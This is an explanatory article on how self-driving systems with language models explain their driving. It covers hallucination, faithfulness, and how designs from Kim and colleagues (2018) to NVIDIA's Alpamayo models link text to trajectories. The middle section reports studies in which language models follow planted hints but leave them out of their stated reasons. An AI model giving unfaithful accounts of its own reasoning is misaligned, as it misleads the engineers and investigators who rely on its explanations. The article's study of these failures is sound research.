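# Explaining self-driving decisions with language models: visual question answering, hallucination and faithfulness

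## What it takes for a driving explanation to be true

Self-driving cars use software to turn sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. Researchers have begun to build language models into that software, partly so that a passenger or an engineer gets a reason in words, such as "slowing for a pedestrian", along with the manoeuvre. An explanation here means any text offered as the reason for a driving action, whichever part of the system produced it. The example claims that there is a pedestrian, that the car is slowing, and that the model slowed the car because of the pedestrian. The first two claims are fairly easy to check, and most of the difficulty is in checking the third, because it is about what happened inside the model.

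### From camera images to a planned path

Engineers long built driving software as a chain of separate modules that detect objects, predict how they will move, plan a path, and operate the steering and pedals. According to *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024), this lets an engineer trace an error to the module it came from. However, a mistake early in the chain passes to every module after it. End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one learned system. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as end-to-end if training optimises the whole mapping from inputs to a driving action or planned path. Such a system may still contain a recognisable map of the road or a list of nearby objects, but training has shaped these to improve the final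 plan.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, illustrates a driving model's inputs and outputs. Each scene includes images from eight cameras covering the full circle around the car, a command (go straight, left or right), and the car's positions over the past four seconds, recorded four times per second, with its velocity and acceleration. From these, a model has to produce a trajectory, which is a list of the car's positions over the next five seconds at the same rate, or twenty points, each a pair of coordinates. The command, speed and past positions are called ego data, and the model receives them as numbers or text, separately from the images.

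Language comes in with the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. Its standard exercise is visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question in words from an image or video: "Is anyone on the crosswalk?" Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, observe that question-and-answer pairs have become the dominant way of adding language to driving datasets. A model that only answers questions does not drive anything, though. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces text and a driving action, usually a trajectory. Hu and colleagues write the general design as

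a = H(F(x))

where x stands for all the inputs, F for the VLM, and H for an "action head", the component that converts the VLM's internal values into the action a.

The type of output head affects how a model's explanation relates to its planned trajectory. A language head produces the trajectory as text. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reproduces a prompt for such a model, which supplies camera images and the car's current velocity and recent states. It asks the model to consider lanes, traffic lights, signs, weather and pedestrians step by step, choose a manoeuvre, and then list positions and velocities for the next three seconds at 0.2-second intervals. The model generates the reasoning and the coordinates as one sequence, computing each part from the parts before it. Other heads calculate the trajectory points directly from the network's internal values or select one of several candidate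 trajectories. In these designs, the network can produce the text and the trajectory through separate pathways.

We can't simply look inside a driving network to see what made the car brake. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) explain in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* that the network has no explainable states or labels, and that its representations are "fully distributed as sets of activations". No single number in it stands for "pedestrian, therefore brake". Another problem is causal confusion, which *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes as a failure to separate spurious correlations from true factors. Ego data, which record the car's own motion, make this confusion more likely. In the training drives, a car that has been slowing for the past second usually keeps slowing. A model can therefore continue braking based on its past positions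 alone, even with a pedestrian in plain view, and produce the same trajectory as if it had responded to the pedestrian.

Kim and colleagues list three reasons to explain a vehicle's decisions: users may accept the vehicle more readily, anticipate what it will do, and communicate with it. Engineers also want explanations so they can find faults. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that missing explanations become a more serious problem once a car is involved in an accident, when investigators want them too. *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists natural-language explanations among the main attractions of putting language models in cars, and hallucination among the main dangers.

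### One crosswalk, four failures

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk with another vehicle some distance ahead. The car slows, and the model outputs "Slowing for a pedestrian on the crosswalk." This explanation can be wrong in four ways.

1. There is no pedestrian. The text contains a claim about the scene that the camera input does not support, which is a hallucination. Anyone with the images can catch it.
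2. There is a pedestrian, but the car slowed because the vehicle ahead was braking. Every noun in the sentence is accurate and the word "for" is false. To catch this, someone has to take the pedestrian out of the input, leave everything else alone and see whether the car still slows.
3. The text has the car stopping, and the trajectory carries it across the crosswalk at constant speed. Text and action lack agreement. Comparing the two outputs is enough to find out, without any camera images.
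4. The pedestrian is there, the car slows, the pedestrian is the reason, and the text still had no part in the decision. Replace the sentence with a different one and the trajectory stays where it was. Nothing on the outside looks wrong.

Changing one input or the reasoning text in this way, while holding everything else fixed, is called an intervention. Only the wrong cause and the idle text require an intervention to detect. It is debatable whether the idle text is a failure at all, since its sentence about the pedestrian is correct. The answer depends on what one wants from an explanation.

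### Plausible, faithful, rationalised

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces human readers, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of an extra text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then comments on another model's decisions. This trains it to write convincing sentences, but nothing guarantees that the sentences match how the other model decided. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on it to understand the model's reasoning, as a judge might with a prediction of reoffending.

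An explanation of a driving decision can be convincing without being true. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports on human-written explanations for the behaviour of autonomous vehicles in short video clips. Raters found explanations more satisfying when the writer had answered a question about the vehicle's purpose rather than a counterfactual question, which discouraged talk of purpose. Whether the driver was a human or a machine made no difference to perceived quality. "Slowing for a pedestrian" explains the car's behaviour by its purpose, so it will probably satisfy a passenger even if the car was responding to the brake lights of the vehicle in front.

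Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would not have needed it. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would reflect nothing about how the system reached its answers. The same standard applies to models designed to be transparent, so Hu and colleagues' description of VLAs as a more interpretable kind of driving model still needs to be tested.

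They also argue that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful at all. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input where the two differ. For example, a driving model's explanations might be faithful enough for red lights but poor for merging traffic.

A rationalisation is an explanation composed to fit an action without access to what caused it. Kim and colleagues contrasted rationalisations of a self-driving car's actions with "introspective" explanations, which are based on the system's internal state. A rationalisation can still be correct. For example, a bystander who sees the car brake and says it must be for the pedestrian will often be right, despite having no access to the car's computation. Kim and colleagues accept that rationalisations can help with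 user acceptance, but think they are less helpful for understanding why the vehicle behaves as it does.

### Two senses of faithful

"Reflects the process" can mean two things. The text may have caused the action, in which case the model computed the trajectory from the words, and different words would have produced a different trajectory. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls this reasoning text "as computation". Or the text may correctly report what caused the action without having been a cause itself. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) turns this second sense into a definition for language models. It measures how strongly each concept in a question affects the answer, then checks whether the explanations often cite the concepts with large effects and seldom cite those with negligible ones. At the crosswalk, the concepts would be the pedestrian, the vehicle ahead and anything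 else that might have slowed the car.

The two senses vary independently, which gives four possible histories behind the same sentence about a pedestrian:

| | The pedestrian made the car slow | The vehicle ahead made the car slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing the text changes the trajectory** | The image of the pedestrian leads to the sentence, and the sentence leads to the braking | Brake lights ahead lead to a sentence about a pedestrian, and that sentence leads to the braking |
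| **Changing the text leaves the trajectory alone** | The pedestrian leads to the braking and, by a separate route, to the sentence | Brake lights lead to the braking, and the sentence is a guess that fits |

A sentence that names the right cause but has no effect on the driving is enough for an investigator, but not for an engineer who hopes to correct the car's driving by correcting its reasoning text. In the upper right cell, the text affects the driving but names the wrong cause, so an experimenter who edits only the text will find that it matters and may call it faithful.

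Something close to that cell occurs in ordinary language models. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In at least 80% of these, the reasoning text did not mention the hint, so earlier work would have called it unfaithful. But when they replaced the text with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of those cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. Where the answer changed, the text had contributed to it while omitting the hint that made the model switch.

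Zaman and Srivastava prefer to call much of this incomplete, because a model sampled repeatedly will often mention the hint. One model given the professor's opinion had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen attempts. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or in marks on the example questions, so incompleteness does not account for everything. A driving explanation that mentions the pedestrian and omits the wet road is incomplete in the same harmless way, but omitting the vehicle that caused the braking is harder to excuse.

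A claim that explanations are faithful means little unless it names the test used, because improving one measure of faithfulness does not reliably improve the others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to score well on one test that tampers with the reasoning text, then applied other tests of the same family. The other scores rose in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another.

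### Why reading the text cannot settle it

All four histories in the table end in the same sentence and the same braking, so a reader who has only the sentence, the images and the trajectory cannot tell the histories apart. Reading a thousand more examples would not help, because they would lack the same information.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows the problem in a case where the cause is known. He gave small language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models he tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. These results are equally consistent with the computation behind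 the explanation never using the expert's opinion and with it using that opinion but leaving it out of the explanation.

Looking inside the network is therefore necessary, but the results can mislead. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern of internal values from which he could recover the planted cue almost perfectly, and editing the network along that pattern produced the largest effect in the study. He then fitted a second pattern the same way but with the cue labels scrambled, so that it carried no information about the cue. Editing along this second pattern reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. A network can therefore contain information about a cause, and react when someone edits that information, even if the explanation didn't use it. His verdict on the main tests is "not established", so the explanations may still have used the cue. These models generated their explanations after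 answering, so the result applies most directly to driving systems that comment on a finished decision and less to those that output their reasoning first.

### Measuring a trajectory

To interpret an intervention, we have to measure how far the trajectory moved. The usual metrics are average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between corresponding points on two trajectories, and final displacement error (FDE), the distance between their end points, both in metres.

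If the road in the crosswalk example is straight, only the distance travelled matters. The crosswalk begins 11 metres ahead of the front bumper, and in the recorded drive the car stops one metre short of it.

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drive | 5 m | 8 m | 10 m | 10 m | | |
| Plan A | 4 m | 6 m | 7 m | 7 m | 2.25 m | 3 m |
| Plan B | 5 m | 8 m | 10 m | 12 m | 0.5 m | 2 m |

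Plan A misses the recorded positions by 1, 2, 3 and 3 metres, an average of 2.25. Plan B misses only the last position and scores better on both measures, but it puts the front of the car on the crosswalk where the pedestrian is walking. Xu and colleagues criticize ADE more generally for comparing a plan with a single recorded future when several would have been reasonable. For their dataset, they had experts rate three alternative trajectories per critical moment on a scale from 0 to 10, and they score a model by how close it comes to the trajectories the experts rated highly.

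ADE can also compare two plans from one model. Suppose the model produces plan A with the text "slowing for a pedestrian" and plan B after an experimenter changes the text to "the road is clear". If the plans lie 1, 2, 3 and 5 metres apart, the ADE is 2.75 metres and the text evidently affected the plan. If both texts give plan A, the ADE is zero and the text had no effect in that scene. Small nonzero values are harder to interpret, since an irrelevant edit may also shift the plan slightly. A low ADE between a plan and the recorded drive is not evidence about the explanation.

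Scoring plans against a recording is called open-loop evaluation. The plan does not affect where the car goes, so after plan B, the next camera image still comes from the recorded drive, in which the car waits in front of the crosswalk. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives the car, normally in a simulator, and its actions affect the next image. If the car rolls onto the crosswalk, the model has to continue from there. The two methods can rank models differently. Guan and colleagues note that open-loop distances often fail to capture collision avoidance, rule compliance or recovery from a model's own mistakes.

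Some tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, simulates the outcome of a plan on real recordings, but the other road users do not react to the car. Hu and colleagues describe it under closed-loop evaluation but label its results open-loop elsewhere.

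## Connecting the explanation to the driving system

Editing an explanation can change the trajectory only if the system has some path from the text to the planner. Several well-known systems have no such path, which is clear from their design without an experiment. A system's design also limits what its explanations can reveal, even when everything works as intended. If the explanation model's only input is the road scene, its text can correctly describe a pedestrian on the crosswalk but cannot show that the driving network failed to detect her.

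Designers have generally connected explanations more closely to the driving system over time, but not steadily. One 2018 system had a tighter connection than some systems from 2023.

### A second model answers the questions

In its classic form, VQA is a choice from a list. The model receives an image I and a question q, computes a probability for every candidate answer y in a fixed list Y, and returns the most probable one:

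ŷ = argmax p(y | I, q), over all y in Y

This formula does not include the driving system. If the question is "Why is the car turning left?", the model can learn from the wording that the car is turning left, but it receives no information about what made the car turn.

In *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2023) presented their work as the first empirical study of this approach to explaining driving actions. The driver was a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, an algorithm suited to continuous controls such as steering and braking. A route planner laid out 15 waypoints through a simulated town. The paper describes the agent's state in terms of those waypoints and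 the car's position, speed, heading and sideways distance from its lane. The agent gained 100 points for reaching its destination and lost 200 for leaving the road or colliding. Along the way, it earned more for moving fast in the direction of the lane and less for drifting out of line.

Once the agent had trained for 500 episodes, Atakishiyev and colleagues recorded its driving as video and sorted frames into five manoeuvres: going straight, turning left or right with the road, and turning left or right at a T-junction. They wrote one "why" question and one answer for each manoeuvre. In their answers, the car goes straight because the road is clear, and it turns with the road because the road bends that way. For turns at a T-junction, the answer is that there is no obstacle on the opposite side and the turn is safe.

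Their answering network combined two existing components. An image network called VGG-19 turned each frame into 4,096 numbers, which a further layer reduced to 1,024. A recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, turned the question into another 1,024 numbers. The system multiplied the two lists entry by entry and passed the result through two more layers, which produced a probability for each of about 1,000 candidate answers. Most of these answers, such as "playing video game", came from an earlier dataset of everyday photographs, and the researchers added five of their own. They fine-tuned the network on 250 frames, 50 per manoeuvre, and tested it on 100 new frames, 20 per manoeuvre, some from a second, similar town.

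It answered 80 of the 100 correctly. It got every frame right for four manoeuvres but missed all 20 ordinary left turns, mostly treating them as right turns. The researchers suggest that ambiguous frames or the shapes of the curves in the training data may be responsible.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because each of the five questions had only one correct answer, so a lookup table would have scored 100% without any images. This also makes the left-turn failures odd, because the network tended to answer that the road was bending to the right even though the question contained the word "left".

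The answering network also receives no data from the agent, such as waypoints, reward or the internal values the agent used to compute its steering. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that they build their explanations "independent of an agent's decisions" and warn that such explanations may not reflect how the agent really decided. They imagine someone asking why the car is turning right when it is turning left. The model might reply that the road is bending to the right, which would be a hallucination.

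The T-junction answers show that an explanation can sound reasonable to a passenger without giving the actual cause. The agent turned left because its planned route went left. The written answer instead cites the absence of an obstacle on the right, but the agent drove in a stationary environment without other traffic, and the paper lists no input that would have let it detect an obstacle.

The researchers suggest that passengers could ask a dashboard about the car's behaviour, and that a stored record of actions, questions and answers could help accident investigators. The design is poorly suited to investigations, because the answers are only what a separate model inferred from the camera image. An investigator could get the same answers after the crash by running that model on the stored video.

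In September 2023 the British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, which replaced the fixed list of answers with free-form language. Such a model generates its answer one word at a time, basing each word on the images, the question and the words so far. Wayve trained LINGO-1 partly on commentary that drivers spoke as they drove, and it could comment continuously on a drive and answer follow-up questions. Wayve described it as an open-loop commentator, meaning that it did not control the car. At best, such a model describes what is in the scene and what a competent driver would probably be reacting to. That can be useful as a second opinion. If the commentary mentions a cyclist while the car keeps accelerating, an engineer has good reason to look more closely.

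### One network produces the text and the controls

Kim and colleagues had already tried in 2018 to produce introspective explanations instead of rationalisations, using a method that relied on visual attention.

Their controller received the latest four video frames from a dashboard camera and divided the scene into a grid of 12 by 20 regions. Each region i had a list of features xᵢ, and the network gave it a weight αᵢ, with all 240 weights adding up to one. It then passed on only the weighted sum:

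y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₂₄₀x₂₄₀

The controller predicted the car's acceleration and change of course from this sum, its memory of earlier frames, and measurements such as speed. A region with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the sum, so the weights show where the visual evidence for an action could have come from. Kim and colleagues built an explanation generator that used these weights. They trained the controller first and then froze it, so that training the generator would not alter the driving. The generator produced a description of the car's action and a reason for it, such as the car slowing down because it is approaching a red light.

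They compared three versions of the generator. With strong alignment, the generator received the controller's own weighted sums, so it worked from the same visual evidence. With weak alignment, it computed its own weights, and training penalised it for departing from the controller's. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The third version, the rationalisation model, computed its own weights without a penalty. All three also received the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course, so even the rationalisation model had the car's next action as an input.

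In one example of the kind of error that alignment should prevent, the controller's attention is on the vehicle in front, but the rationalisation model's attention misses that vehicle and the model gives a right turn as the reason. The aligned models instead give the slow movement of the car in front as the reason.

Human ratings of 250 video intervals, which measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, separated the versions much less clearly. Judges accepted the explanations from weak alignment in 66.0% of cases, from the rationalisation model in 64.0% and from strong alignment in 62.4%. Weak alignment led the rationalisation model by five clips. Strong alignment, the version most tightly connected to the controller, came last. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because a controller also attends to places where a stop sign could be, which confuses the generator.

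Attention is also only partial evidence of which regions affected the action. A region with no weight can't have contributed to the sum, but one with a high weight may still have made no difference. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. An earlier method removes the parts of the attention map that don't affect the output, but they left applying it to future work. Sparse attention maps, which concentrate on few regions, produced better explanations but slightly worse driving predictions. At the setting they used for the human ratings, the controller's average error in acceleration was 2.68 m/s², compared with 2.29 when they did not push it towards sparse maps.

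At most, this design can report in words which regions the controller attended to. If the pedestrian and the brake lights of the vehicle ahead fall in the same region, the weights cannot distinguish them, and the generator produces whichever reason human annotators tended to give for similar scenes. The controller also never receives the text, so editing the text cannot change the driving, and the explanation can be faithful only as a report.

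ADAPT, which Bu Jin and colleagues published in 2023, replaced these components with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One video encoder feeds both a text generator, which produces a description and a reason, and a predictor of control signals such as speed and course. The researchers trained the two together, which encourages the encoder to represent features that are useful for both tasks. However, the two outputs do not have to use the same features. The text generator might rely on features of the traffic light while the control predictor relies on how the scene has been moving past the camera, and both could still score well.

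DriveGPT4, from Zhenhua Xu and colleagues later in 2023, removed the separate control output. It is a language model that takes video, answers questions about what the vehicle is doing and why, and also gives the next speed and turning angle as text. Because these values are text, they can follow the explanation in the same conversation, and the model can base them partly on what it has already written. DriveGPT4 predicted only the next control values, not a path several seconds long, but it is an early version of the text-first designs that followed.

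### Questions that lead to a plan

DriveLM, a dataset that Sima, Renz and colleagues introduced at the end of 2023, arranges questions and answers in a graph. Each node is a question with its answer, and an edge means that one answer depends on another. The questions cover perception (what is on the road?), then prediction (what will it do next?), then planning (what should the car do?). The final stages are a short statement of the car's behaviour and the car's trajectory.

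In the crosswalk example, a model would first report a pedestrian at the kerb, then that she is about to cross, then that the car should slow down. The baseline system that accompanied the dataset gives the model its earlier answers as context for the next question. If the model first reports an empty crosswalk, the mistake carries into its later answers, much as errors spread through the older modular systems.

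If the car fails to slow, an engineer can go through the answers and find the earliest wrong one, such as a missed pedestrian or a bad guess about her movements. A single-sentence explanation doesn't allow this. But the diagnosis depends on the model having used those answers. The model has access to the images at every stage, so it may base its plan on them and not use the answer about the pedestrian. The dataset's designers also chose the order of the questions, and the network need not process a scene in that order.

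A graph can also contain much correct information without identifying what mattered. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) inspected DriveLM's annotations for objects they could remove from the images. In most samples, they found no single removable object that a driving model's own reasoning would identify as directly relevant to its manoeuvre.

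### Planning heads beside the language model

Most VLAs generate their reasoning text before the trajectory. If x stands for the images, ego data and any instructions, y for the text and τ for the trajectory, then the model first draws y and then τ:

p(y, τ | x) = p(y | x) · p(τ | y, x)

Generating the text before the trajectory doesn't guarantee that the car acts on its stated reasons, though engineers often cite this order as grounds for believing that it does. The second factor, p(τ | y, x), contains x as well as y, so the model can compute the trajectory directly from the images and ego data and ignore the text. In that case, p(τ | y, x) equals p(τ | x). Systems differ considerably in how they use y and x to produce the trajectory.

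OmniDrive, a 2024 system that NVIDIA researchers helped develop, is the clearest case of explanations being separate from driving decisions. According to Manalu and colleagues, its planning head does not take the reasoning output as an input, so they left it out of their study of how editing a model's text affects the trajectory. Changing "slow down" to "proceed" in OmniDrive's text would not change the trajectory. The text could still be an accurate report, because the language model and the planning head may respond to the same features of the scene.

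ORION, which Fu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, has a narrow connection between its language model and its planner. One module condenses the history of several camera views, and the language model then works through several rounds of questions and answers about the scene. A special planning token follows. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word, that the model represents internally as a list of numbers. The planning token's list goes to the separate planner, which generates the trajectory without receiving the written sentences.

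ORION's text can still affect the plan, because the language model computes the planning token's numbers from everything before it, including the model's own answers. If the model has written that a pedestrian is crossing, that may change the numbers and therefore the plan. But the numbers also depend on the images, and a person looking at the numbers cannot tell whether the planner received "pedestrian", "brake" or something with no name. At best, the text is part of the reason for the plan, and confirming this requires an intervention.

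### Reasoning and trajectory in one sequence

EMMA, which Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo introduced in October 2024, has no separate planner. It builds on Google's Gemini model and represents nearly everything except the camera images as text, including the car's past positions, the navigation command and the planned trajectory. In its reasoning mode, the model describes the scene, lists the critical objects and their locations, describes what they are doing and gives a general driving decision. It then generates the trajectory's coordinates as ordinary decimal numbers.

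EMMA uses a language head, so when it generates the first digit of a coordinate, its context includes the words about the pedestrian, the images and the past positions. The system doesn't need to translate between a decision in words and a decision in metres. However, digits are an awkward way to describe motion, because the format allows paths that no car could follow.

AutoVLA, from Zhou and colleagues in 2025, also generates its reasoning and trajectory as a single sequence, but it represents the trajectory with action tokens instead of digits. It adds a codebook of physical actions to the vocabulary of an existing VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, and each new token represents a short piece of vehicle motion. The reasoning comes first, and Manalu and colleagues point out that editing it directly changes the context from which the model generates the trajectory. AutoVLA can also skip the reasoning in scenes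 it classes as simple, so some of its trajectories come without an explanation.

In these systems, the text can be a step in computing the action, so correcting a mistaken "the road is clear" should also correct the driving. Testing whether trained models behave this way requires experiments that edit their text.

A single sequence isn't always enough to run such an experiment. Manalu and colleagues also examined Impromptu VLA and AutoDrive-R², but excluded both. Impromptu VLA produces a fixed planning template, so there is no scene-specific reason to change. AutoDrive-R² writes its coordinates as free text and doesn't state its decision separately, so the researchers could not edit its reasoning without disrupting the coordinates.

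### The Alpamayo models

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models combine text-first reasoning with a separate trajectory generator. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the NVIDIA paper that introduced them, arranges the model's data in the order

[images, ego-motion, reasoning, trajectory]

where each part depends on all the parts before it. The company renamed the model Alpamayo 1 in January 2026, but its paper and download page keep the old name, as NVIDIA's *LLM Info* notes. The public version joins a language backbone of 8.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to an "action expert" of 2.3 billion, according to NVIDIA.

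The backbone reads the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes what NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, a short statement that links a driving decision to its causes. It might say that the car should nudge left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side of the road. While the backbone processes this sequence, it stores two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, in a KV-cache. Later tokens use these to retrieve information from earlier ones. The action expert generates the trajectory from the cache for the images, motion and reasoning.

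The expert doesn't generate the trajectory point by point. It starts with random numbers for the whole plan, 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, and improves all of them together over several steps:

aₜ₊δ = aₜ + δ · v(aₜ, o, Reason)

Here aₜ is the current version of the plan, o stands for the images and ego-motion, and v is the direction in which the expert has learned to adjust the plan. With the default step size δ = 0.1, the expert turns noise into a usable plan in ten steps. This method, called flow matching, belongs to the same family as the diffusion models that generate images.

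Simple equations of motion then convert accelerations and curvatures into positions. On a straight road, a car at 10 m/s with a planned acceleration of −2 m/s² covers 0.99 metres in a tenth of a second and slows to 9.8 m/s. Repeating the calculation 64 times gives a trajectory of 6.4 seconds. This path is much less likely to contain impossible jumps than freely generated coordinates.

During training, the backbone also learns to produce the trajectory, as 128 tokens that follow the reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* is slightly inconsistent about whether the model uses these tokens when it drives. The caption of its overview figure describes the expert as converting them into smooth waypoints, while the detailed account states that they are not used and that the expert works from the cache. NVIDIA also blocks the expert's training errors from changing the backbone, so an expert that learns to brake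 late does not teach the backbone to write a different reason. A later training stage rewards the backbone for text that matches its trajectories.

Alpamayo generates the trajectory with a second network, but this network has access to similar information to a coordinate token in EMMA. Both draw on stored information about the images, past positions and reasoning text. Alpamayo's second network has its own parameters, however, so it may learn to use this information differently. In both models, the stored numbers for the word "pedestrian" contain more than the word itself, since the backbone computed them after processing the images.

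*Alpamayo-R1* argues that decisions in the reasoning "should directly condition or control" the trajectory. The architecture provides conditioning, but control would require the expert to rely on what it receives. The paper warns that imitating written explanations does not force the reasoning and trajectory to match, and that the model may hallucinate causes that are absent from the scene.

Alpamayo 1.5, a later version from March 2026, added navigation guidance and could answer users' questions (NVIDIA, *Alpamayo 1.5 10B*, 2026). It was also trained with reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues say the R1 model they ran had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so their results may not apply to the fully trained version in the R1 paper.

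Alpamayo 2 Super followed on 4 August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026). It has a 32-billion-parameter backbone and a 2-billion-parameter action expert, and it can use up to seven cameras. It can produce a trajectory with its reasoning, produce labels for manoeuvres such as yielding or changing lanes, answer questions about the scene and write explanations for existing recordings. NVIDIA states that the action expert converts the model's "internal representation" into a trajectory, so the basic connection is the same as in 2025.

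NVIDIA lists question answering as a separate output from the reasoning that accompanies a trajectory. If a passenger asks why the car has stopped, the answer comes from the same backbone that helped plan the stop, which is better than an answer from an unrelated model. But an answer generated afterward can't have contributed to the stop. As an explanation, it is closer to LINGO-1's commentary than to reasoning text that the planner received beforehand.

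### Does the car generate its reasoning at every step?

In the 2025 model it does. *Alpamayo-R1* states that the architecture generates reasoning for every input, and it reports how long each part takes on an NVIDIA RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell graphics processor:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 3.43 ms |
| Processing the inputs in the language backbone | 16.54 ms |
| Generating 40 tokens of reasoning | 70 ms |
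| Generating the trajectory in five steps | 8.75 ms |
| Total | 99 ms |

The paper gives 100 milliseconds as a typical limit for real-time driving, so the model only just meets it. Generating the text takes about 70% of the model's running time, and a version that outputs only a trajectory needs 29 milliseconds. The separate action expert generates the trajectory in 8.75 milliseconds. Generating it as tokens would take 222 milliseconds and bring the total to 312. NVIDIA also used the model to drive a test vehicle on city streets. For future work, the paper suggests reasoning on demand, where the model would write text only for difficult or ambiguous scenes.

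NVIDIA proposes the larger 2 Super mainly for use outside the car, as an offline teacher for training smaller models and as a critic or a source of labels. Developers can also compare a deployed model's behaviour with the teacher's. Suppose a small model brakes at the crosswalk and an engineer later runs 2 Super on the same video. The text it produces may explain 2 Super's own trajectory well, but it is a different network's rationalisation of the small model's braking. The two models share some training history, which makes it more likely that the small model braked for a similar reason but does not establish that it did.

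In November 2026, NVIDIA presented Alpamayo 2 Edge, its model for use in the car. It has a 2-billion-parameter backbone and runs on DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer designed for vehicles. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), the model reasons "adaptively", generating text only when needed, which saves computation during routine driving. An AI-generated summary at the top of that post gives the time from camera image to trajectory as 160 to 190 milliseconds. The earlier model took 99 milliseconds, but on different hardware, so the two times aren't comparable.

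For much of an ordinary drive, 2 Edge, the newest onboard model, produces a trajectory but no reasoning text, so any explanation of those moments has to come from somewhere else. Skipping the text is a sensible use of limited computing power, but it is a problem for anyone who expects the text to serve as a record. Crashes also happen in scenes that a model doesn't classify as difficult. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian at a crosswalk, it may also classify the scene as routine and produce no text, leaving investigators without an explanation if there is a crash.

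### What each design permits

The table orders the designs by how directly the text can influence the trajectory. The last column gives the best case, where the text is accurate and the system fully uses its connections.

| Design | Examples | Path from text to driving | What the text could reveal at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model answers questions or comments | Atakishiyev and colleagues (2023), LINGO-1 (2023) | None | What is in the scene, and what would normally explain the manoeuvre |
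| Text generator follows the controller's attention | Kim and colleagues (2018) | None; information flows from the controller to the text | Which parts of the image the controller gave weight to |
| Text and driving outputs share a network | ADAPT (2023), OmniDrive (2024) | None between the two outputs | Features of the scene that may also have influenced the driving |
| Chained questions | DriveLM (2023) | Earlier answers are context for later ones and for the plan | The stage at which a mistake first appeared |
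| Planner receives one planning token | ORION (2025) | Through a single list of numbers, which also depends on the images | A reason that contributed to the plan |
| Text and driving output in one sequence | DriveGPT4 (2023), EMMA (2024), AutoVLA (2025) | Direct, alongside the images and any ego data | A reason from which the model computed the plan |
| Separate generator reads the language model's cache | Alpamayo models (2025–2026) | Direct, alongside the images and ego data, when the model generates text | A reason from which the action expert computed the plan |

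## Writing and scoring the reference explanations

Models learn to explain driving by imitating examples. Each example pairs a stretch of driving with a reference, the text that the dataset treats as the correct explanation. Developers score a model by comparing its text with references that were not used in training. Ideally, a reference would state what a driving network was responding to, but nobody can look that up. Kim and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they could not obtain a real ground truth for their own dataset, because people cannot report what a vehicle controller was "thinking". The content of a reference depends instead on who wrote it and what they could see.

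### Where the texts come from

Kim and colleagues built the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X) from 6,984 dashboard-camera videos of people driving, about 40 seconds each. They recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to imagine they were driving instructors. The annotators marked where each action began and ended, then typed what the driver was doing and, in a separate box, why. For example, the car moves into the left lane because the school bus in front of it is stopping. The dataset has more than 26,000 annotated actions.

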